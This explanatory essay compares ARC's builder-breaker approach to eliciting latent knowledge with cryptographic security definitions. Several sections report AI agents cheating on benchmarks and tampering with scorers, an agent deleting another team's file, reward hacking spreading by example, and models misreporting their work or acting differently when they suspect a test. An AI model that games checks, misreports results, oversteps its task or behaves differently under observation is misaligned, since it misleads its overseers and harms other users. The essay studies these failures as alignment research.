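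The researchers then tried these oracles on models that conceal information. Twenty models had learned to play Taboo, in which they hint at a word such as "moon" but never say it. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique for reading a network's internals. On models that secretly follow a coded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat every earlier method on three of four tasks. On the fourth, a method that used only the model's text did better.

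A follow-up, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), points out that an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was reading and then answer from that text alone, which complicates evaluation. This is close to what the human simulator, ARC's bad reporter, does with the footage. Experimenters therefore face a similar problem in practice, though they have not shown how often real oracles work this way.

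The Taboo result avoids the problem because the secret word appears nowhere in the prompt, so an oracle that names it must have read something the model had learned. But the oracle failed on nearly four in five tries, and people could identify the failures only because they already knew the word.

Other work from 2026 tries different methods on the same kind of test. *MechELK* (2026) uses quirky models as one of its benchmarks. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the reporter inside the model by training a second personality with direct access to the model's internal states. Experimenters planted the secrets in the quirky and Taboo models, as Anthropic planted the hidden objective in its auditing exercise, so success shows that a method can recover the kind of knowledge that people know how to plant.

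### Cheating on the benchmark

One story in *My research methodology* describes a failure that nobody has to plant, in which an AI designs a new computing cluster and corrupts the benchmarks that its developers use to estimate the cluster's performance. In 2021, Christiano thought this sort of failure was likely to happen eventually, but far from certain, and that it might take a long time.

Agents now cheat on tests often enough that companies publish comparisons of their cheating rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that an older Google model, Gemini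 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%.

These rates include failures other than the kind in Christiano's story. Besides tampering with the scorer, Gray Swan counts crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Deleting the file was closer to recklessness than to faking a result.

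*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study of hacking tasks, comes closer to the imagined failure. It gave 22 models 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. In the other passes, they cheated by, for example, looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. The pass rate therefore overstated their skill by more than half. Explicit rules and warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to.

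Kouremetis notes that the US standards agency NIST had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of its logs for the same benchmark. The two audits covered different runs, and NIST cautions that its software may have missed cases. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat any of these rates as a fixed property of a model.

There is now no doubt that models cheat on the tests used to score them, but it is less clear whether they do so for the reason Christiano describes. In his scenario, the AI understands the world better than its judges do, and its search for plans that look good leads it to a convincing fiction. An agent can cheat by looking up a solution without understanding more than its judges.

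The best evidence about causes suggests that agents cheat partly because they have seen others do it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. This fits the idea that a system pursues whatever earns approval. But 94% of agents who had seen a teammate cheat successfully also cheated. On a new problem with no shared record, 70% of the agents who had earlier seen such a cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not.

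Rejecting a cheat gave little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat they saw. ARC's stories are about what training selects for in a single model, and they did not predict that bad behaviour would spread by example. A breaker who considers only one model at a time could miss such failures.

The cheating also defeats weaker oversight than the AI in Christiano's story does. It fools automatic scoring, but auditors who read the records of a run can usually see what happened. Christiano's AI would fool people who had examined its plan as carefully as they could.

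One recent case comes a little closer to that. In November 2026 the pseudonymous researcher peralice tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The automatic grader flagged some runs as cheating, but the model's account of its work was so plausible that peralice at first suspected a fault in the grader. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. This was not the failure ARC fears, because a second reading was enough to catch it, but the model had come close to winning approval by describing its work falsely.

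### When the model suspects a test

All these measurements assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as elsewhere. However, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) notes that models often recognise a test, speculate about its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. If the tests represent ordinary use, one can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. Now suppose it suspected a test in 960 of them, and it behaves better when it suspects one. Only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and 40 clean results can't rule out a misbehavior rate of 7% at the same confidence level. Even those 40 may not help, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

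But suspecting that it is being tested does not always change a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was meant to measure improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. Models may therefore do badly in a safety test because they have misjudged its purpose, which would make them look more dangerous than they are.

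Fable 5.2 shows the opposite risk. In one of peralice's tasks, it took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line telling it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result does not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, since the model was told through the added line that it was being tested and given a hint about what the test measured.

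Developers can rely less on tests by watching models at work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. But a monitor usually has to read an agent's actions and written reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening.

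ARC's breaker does not have this difficulty, because a breaker working on paper can specify what the model does when it believes nobody is checking. That specification may be wrong, and researchers would need evidence about unobserved behaviour to find out. Such evidence becomes harder to collect as models get better at recognising tests.

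## What alignment lacks that a security definition has

People can argue about a safety test after seeing its results, because the model may have recognised the test or misjudged its purpose. ARC's players can argue about a counterexample in much the same way. Cryptographers have most of that argument in advance, while they write the definition, and afterwards an attack either wins the game or loses it. The chosen-plaintext game for encryption and ARC's game for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) differ in every part:

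| Part | Chosen-plaintext game | Builder-breaker game for ELK |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Any program that runs in feasible time | An imagined model in a plausible world, which a person describes |
| What it may do | Submit up to q pairs of messages and see one of each pair encrypted | Anything the players cannot rule out |
| What counts as winning | Guessing a hidden bit noticeably more than half the time | An unambiguously wrong answer from a model that knew better |
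| Judge | A referee who compares two bits | Human judgement |
| What the defence assumes | That a named problem is hard | Whatever the builder can defend about trained networks |
| Finished result | A theorem that limits every feasible attacker's advantage | A strategy for which nobody can find a plausible failure story |

### The attacker and its limits

The encryption theorem covers every feasible program, but ARC's breaker has to invent a future model's way of thinking before each argument can start.

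Alignment also lacks a defined limit on what that model can do. In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, adamShimi (2022) pointed out that most cryptographic guarantees assume an attacker restricted to polynomial-time computation. Nobody has a similar restriction on how much a future AI could work out or change, apart from the laws of physics. He thought that none of the familiar cryptographic tools would be secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Shannon's one-time pad is, but it requires a key as long as the message.

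adamShimi would accept a solution that needs no bound, a bound that really holds, or a bound that developers enforce. He warned against assuming a bound only because it makes a proof possible. ARC tried to do without one when it asked for a strategy that works however large the model grows.

Cryptographers also name the assumption behind a proof, so that others can attack the assumption separately. Christiano's method allows this. In *My research methodology*, he describes adding an assumption about the world and then discarding every failure story that violates it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that people with an aligned AI can gain influence by any means available to an equally capable unaligned AI.

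A reader of the essay thought alignment researchers were far too reluctant to add such assumptions. He suggested assuming that a predictor is very unlikely to forecast that a computer will be untouched after actions that rewrite it. Experiments could support or undermine this assumption. Assumptions like this would give outsiders something to refute, as the RSA challenge numbers do. But ARC has not yet found a set of assumptions that imply some training strategy produces an honest reporter.

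### Who decides what a model knows

Christiano and colleagues came closer to a definition in an appendix than their story about the vault suggests. They start with a network, a loss function and a training algorithm. A solution changes the network so that it can also answer questions, without using much more computation in training, and the result must meet three conditions:

1. It runs in about the same time as the original network.
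2. When nobody asks it anything, its loss is about as low as the original's.
3. It never gives an answer A if it unambiguously "knows" that another answer A′ is better.

A referee could check the first two conditions with a clock and a test set. For the third, the paper could offer only a list of signs of knowledge, such as that the model's output would have scored much worse in a world where A was the better answer. The paper says a formal definition of the problem is unlikely until somebody solves it, and that it will rely on human judgement until then.

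Their most precise example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The predictor has the rules and a list of possible histories, each with a probability. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain these numbers using objects such as "D", which has five cells and moves diagonally.

Suppose someone asks whether there is a D at a certain place at step 30. The honest answer is the total probability of the histories that contain D's five-cell pattern there at that step. If the predictor has narrowed the possibilities to three histories with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the pattern occurs in the first two, that total is 0.9. The human simulator instead reduces each history to its cell counts and reports what a person would conclude from those counts.

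In this small universe, a referee could judge a reporter without intuition by computing the sum and comparing it with the reporter's answer. This is possible because the example includes a translation of "D" into five cells. For a real diamond and a real network, ELK is supposed to find that translation. Cryptographers avoid this difficulty because their referee tossed the coin and already knows the hidden bit.

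ARC still had no such dictionary in 2026. In the discussion that followed his return to ARC, Christiano said he was working on computational phenomena whose meaning is exactly defined, and planned to move on to things people can observe. He expected hidden facts, such as whether a diamond is present, to cause trouble. He proposed defining the diamond's presence as whatever causes certain regularities in people's observations, but called this far from a complete story.

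Another participant doubted that anyone could recover the relevant facts from a model's computation. Whether an employee has done what a manager wanted depends on the manager's purpose, possible mistakes in the request and what happened in the meantime, and none of this is in the employee's head alone. This is a good objection to a general definition of alignment. It has less force against ELK, which Christiano and colleagues restricted to plain questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, that don't depend on what anybody intended.

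### Christiano's defence of imprecision

Christiano expected theorists to dislike this vagueness. To them, a worst case is something like a particular graph (a set of points joined by links) on which an algorithm runs slowly, not a plausible story about an AI. He offered three replies in *My research methodology*.

He pointed out that modern cryptography also began informally. People told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security. The inventors of zero-knowledge proofs also worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them. He admitted most of theoretical computer science gets through this informal stage quickly, but he attributed that partly to taste and thought too few people had tried his approach for anyone to call alignment slow.

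The dates support his view. Researchers proposed public-key encryption in 1976, and Goldwasser and Micali had their definition by 1982. Counting from Shannon's paper, the definition took 33 years. ARC published the SmartVault problem in December 2021, and five years without a full definition is not unusual by comparison.

The rest of the record is less favourable, since attackers broke many of the ciphers designed without a definition. Cryptography's history therefore supports informal work as a route to a definition, but gives little support to relying on the methods that work produces before a definition exists, as ARC would if it adopted a strategy after some years of failed attacks on it. Cryptographers also had something easier to define, because a message is a string of bits and they did not have to explain what it would mean for a ciphertext to know something.

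Christiano next replied that people can make a vague case precise when they need to. A theorist might imagine a graph made of two dense clusters with only two links between them, and sketch how an algorithm would fail on it. The theorist could list every point and link, but rarely has to. Christiano's failure stories also start as sketches. He conceded that nobody can fully specify a story about the world, because too much is going on in it. He also conceded that traditional theorists therefore have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case.

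His last reply was that he can make most of his stories specific in the ways that matter. For example, if a model reasons by logical deduction, he can specify its formal language and the order in which it searches for proofs, then show in a toy setting why it misbehaves. He has turned out to be largely right. The game of life example is exact, and so is the version of the human simulator in the theorem by Friedl and his co-authors. The step from the toy setting to a real network remains vague.

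Wei Dai, a programmer known for a widely used cryptography library, asked why the comparison with cryptography did not make Christiano much more pessimistic, given how often systems with security proofs have failed. Christiano answered that for almost any practical system with a proof, someone with a theory background could soon describe an attack that the proof does not rule out. In his experience, such gaps persist mainly because people do not care enough about security to close them. He proposed SSH as a test and guessed that any material weakness in its proof was probably already known.

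The earlier history of SSH only partly fits this view. The missing length field is obvious once someone points it out, but seven years passed between the proof and the published attack.

### When is a failure story good enough?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, liked Christiano's method but asked how Christiano could tell when a failure story was compelling enough that he should go back to looking for a new algorithm. Shah's example was iterated amplification, an earlier proposal of Christiano's for supervising a strong AI by breaking hard questions into pieces small enough for people and AI assistants to answer. By about 2016 people were objecting that some tasks don't break up this way, such as translating between two languages when each helper knows only one of them. Christiano's later argument against the proposal seemed to Shah like a clearer and more general form of the same objection.

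Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until somebody proves it implausible, which is a low bar. Yet until mid-2017 he thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes, and he decided only by early 2018 that it needed more fundamental additions. This was partly because he had not yet worked out exactly what a safe system had to do, which made it hard for him to recognise a counterexample to his own proposal.

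Shah also wrote a story that fits any training method. Developers train a model but fail to consider some circumstance. The model learns a rule that works in every case they considered and fails in that one, which then occurs. This is always possible, so the story would defeat every strategy. Christiano said he starts from much the same story, but then asks what the rule is, what the circumstance is, and why the combination leads the AI to kill people. He adds detail only a limited number of times, since nobody could fill in a billion parameters one by one.

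The two agreed that this takes discretion, and Shah did not think he could apply the method himself. That is a weakness in a method ARC compares to proof and experiment, since two cryptographers who disagree about whether an attack works can run it to find out.

An anonymous entrant in ARC's 2022 contest, who had experience exploiting complex technical systems but none in AI safety, ran into the same problem. *Can you be Not Even Wrong in AI Alignment?* reproduces the entry, which reduces the SmartVault to three switches. The Observable is on when a diamond is visible, whether real or fake. The Secret is on when the diamond is fake. The AI reads both and sets the third switch, the Answer, but the training data may contain only information available to a person. So when the Observable is on, the AI cannot learn from the data to answer differently depending on the Secret.

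This is a small version of the human simulator problem, and the reduction leaves out the structure inside the network, which ARC hoped to use. But the entrant also asked what a builder may assume about that structure, such as whether the AI could be partly analogue or whether reading its memory might change its contents. The entrant argued that ARC had to say at some point "we are defending against an AI that is built like X", because otherwise it could dismiss every solution by imagining a different AI. ARC sent some short comments about the entrant's experience of the problem, but none about the analysis.

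It is fair to ask ARC to specify in advance which AIs a strategy must handle, because cryptographers could break any scheme if they were free to give the attacker new powers after reading the design. ARC has good reason to hesitate, since it wants a strategy that still works when people change how they develop AI. But it could publish several descriptions of possible AIs in advance and let builders choose which ones to defend against. Cryptographers similarly keep separate definitions for attackers who can and cannot obtain decryptions.

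In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski suggests relaxing the standard instead. In his version of the game, the builder may argue that a plan will probably work, but must write down every assumption used to dismiss a counterexample as improbable. Suppose a plan works if at least one of several fair coins lands heads, and the breaker objects that they could all land tails. With ten coins the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be catastrophic, but with billions of coins it is small enough to ignore. The breaker may also argue that an improbable failure is one of many similar ones, which together are too likely to dismiss.

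Demski's rules would have changed some of ARC's rounds. To defeat a penalty on computation time, the breaker needed both an enormous predictor and easy human inference. Demski's rules would have required the players to say how likely that combination was. Their estimates would have been unreliable, because nobody knows the odds for future networks as we know them for coins, but readers could have seen where the players disagreed.

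Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, had a different objection. He thought the game leads players to treat one speculative danger after another as settled, until they are searching a tiny and contorted part of the solution space. In his example, developers take a network already trained on human data and reward it for approaching a diamond. A breaker might conclude that simple rewards will not work because the network could learn to model the process that hands out rewards. Turner would rather find out which training settings lead the network to do that.

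Demski replied that the builder may run such experiments as a move in the game, but he was wary of extending results from current networks to far more capable ones. Turner then accepted that he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it rather than its ideal form. His complaint still matters, because a player who only needs to describe a possible failure has little reason to measure how often it occurs.

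### Is a trained model an adversary?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, argued in 2017 that the field needs the "security mindset" of the best computer security experts, which he distinguished from ordinary paranoia. An ordinarily paranoid administrator guards the file of users' passwords against theft, while one with the security mindset stores only a hash of each password, from which a thief cannot feasibly recover a strong password. The system then doesn't depend on the file staying secret. The goal is a short argument for safety that rests on few assumptions, because a list of blocked attacks, however long, may be missing one.

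Demski sees ARC's game as a way to build such an argument, and proposes counting how many of its assumptions can fail before it no longer holds. If three arguments each rely on a different two of three assumptions, any one assumption can fail and one argument will still hold. Google and Cloudflare had this kind of margin when they combined SIKE with an elliptic-curve method. Demski notes that it is easy to inflate the count by including inconclusive arguments.

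In 2018 Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a reason to take such precautions even against a network with no malicious intent, which is that optimisation makes rare things common. A number drawn at random from the standard bell curve has about one chance in 32,000 of being greater than 4, but the largest of a million such numbers is almost certain to be greater than 4.

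The search in the SmartVault has the same effect. Suppose one plan in a million would fool the reporter. A plan chosen at random is then almost certainly harmless. But a search through ten million random plans comes across at least one that would fool the reporter with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷) ≈ 99.995%

and it will choose that plan if the forecast footage looks better than the rest.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that computer security is a poor guide to training AIs to have good values. He argued that mathematical laws govern training, and there is usually no intelligent opponent looking for flaws in the method. He agreed that a misaligned AI would be an opponent, but said the research aims to avoid creating one. He also argued that good values cannot require perfect resistance to manipulation, because people do not have it. A critic answered that developers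 must choose the loss function and the training data before they know what kind of AI will result, so they need to consider a possible opponent at that stage.

Christiano had expressed a similar doubt in 2021. Alignment seemed to him more about not introducing an adversary than about defeating one, and he was unsure whether that game works like the one in computer security.

Pope is right that gradient descent is not an adversary. But his argument does not cover the SmartVault, where a search for plans with attractive footage can find ones that the reporter describes wrongly, even if no part of the system is malicious. A security definition for ELK could treat that search as the attacker and limit the number of plans it may examine, as the encryption game limits the attacker to q pairs of messages. The definition would apply whether or not the AI was malicious, so nobody would have to decide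 that question first.

### Is the worst case too strict?

The worst case can be badly misleading when nothing is searching for rare failures. People had used the simplex method successfully for decades when, in 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed distorted cubes on which a standard version of the method visits every corner. In 50 dimensions, such a cube has 2⁵⁰ corners, more than a quadrillion.

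Averaging over random problems does not fully explain this success, since the problems people actually solve are not random. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced a measure between the two extremes in 2001, called smoothed analysis. An opponent chooses the input x, and random noise then changes it slightly. If T is the running time, σ the size of the noise and g a random draw from the bell curve for each number in the input, the two measures are:

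worst case = max over x of T(x)

smoothed = max over x of the average over g of T(x + σg)

Suppose an algorithm takes a number between 0 and 1 and finishes in one second, except in a single stretch one billionth wide, where it needs a million seconds. Its worst case is more than eleven days. If noise moves the input to a random point in a window one thousandth wide, the chance of landing in the bad stretch is at most one in a million, so the average time is at most about two seconds, whichever input the opponent chose. The smoothed running time is the highest such average the opponent can force. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method, it grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/σ, where σ measures the size of the noise.

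In a smoothed version of ARC's game, a counterexample would count only if it survived small changes to its details. This might rule out some contrived counterexamples, but not the human simulator. That counterexample does not depend on any finely balanced number, only on training questions that people always judge correctly and, later, plans whose flaws they cannot detect.

Smoothed analysis also requires the noise to come after the opponent's choice. This holds when a program slightly changes the figures in an airline's scheduling problem, because nothing adjusts the problem in response. But if developers altered a reporter at random before using it, the AI could search for plans that fool the altered version. Attackers beat randomised defences for image classifiers in a related way, by taking the randomness into account.

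adamShimi has used smoothed analysis to make a more pessimistic point. In an earlier essay, he compared alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. Nobody can collect data on it or try out a drug, so the usual methods of science and engineering lose much of their power. He concluded that alignment researchers should borrow ways of reasoning from every field that has useful ones, and took several from theoretical computer science.

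One of his examples is the claim that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from gaining power and protecting itself. Turner and his colleagues proved a version of this for simple models of decision-making. They showed that, under certain symmetries, if you shuffle which outcomes a goal rewards, a majority of the shuffled goals favour power-seeking. The harmless goals resemble the rare inputs on which the simplex method is slow, because a small disturbance is likely to lead away from them. This helps users of the simplex method, but it makes it harder for developers to specify a harmless goal. The theorem is about the proportion of goals that favour power-seeking, not how likely training is to produce each one, so it can't be used to calculate the probability of a bad outcome.

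He also borrowed from computer science the habit of comparing how hard two problems are. Someone who cannot run five kilometres cannot run a marathon. Similarly, if an easy version of a task is impossible, so is the harder one, so theorists trying to prove impossibility look for the easiest version that is still impossible. ARC reasons like this when it tests strategies on tidy Bayes nets. A computer scientist would first prove that any solution to the messy problem also gives a solution to the tidy one. ARC has a strong intuition that it should, but no proof, and an intuition can guide research without being enough to support an impossibility theorem.

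### How long current methods may last

The worst-case standard is easier to justify if ordinary methods are likely to fail. Christiano gave them a 20–30% chance of breaking down. One participant in the 2026 discussion found the implied 70–80% chance of success hard to understand, since current models already fail to do what their developers intend. Christiano explained that he meant only that the methods could in principle keep producing competitive work without a takeover. He thought a takeover was fairly likely even if the methods could work, because developers would not apply them well enough. He considered this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's, since improving how developers use existing methods might then help more than such a project.

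The participant was much more pessimistic about the methods. They said that most of what people call alignment research consists of adjusting models' training environments, and that the case for this working on superintelligence is very weak, though success is not impossible. They added that recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at similar rates across models, even though some developers had invested far more in alignment than others. Christiano was more optimistic about adjusting training.

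Neither side had a calculation that could settle the matter. Christiano said he mainly wanted ARC's methods to work even if competitive training reliably produces models that game the training. He argued that the other approaches depend on finding training settings that prevent this without making the models much less capable.
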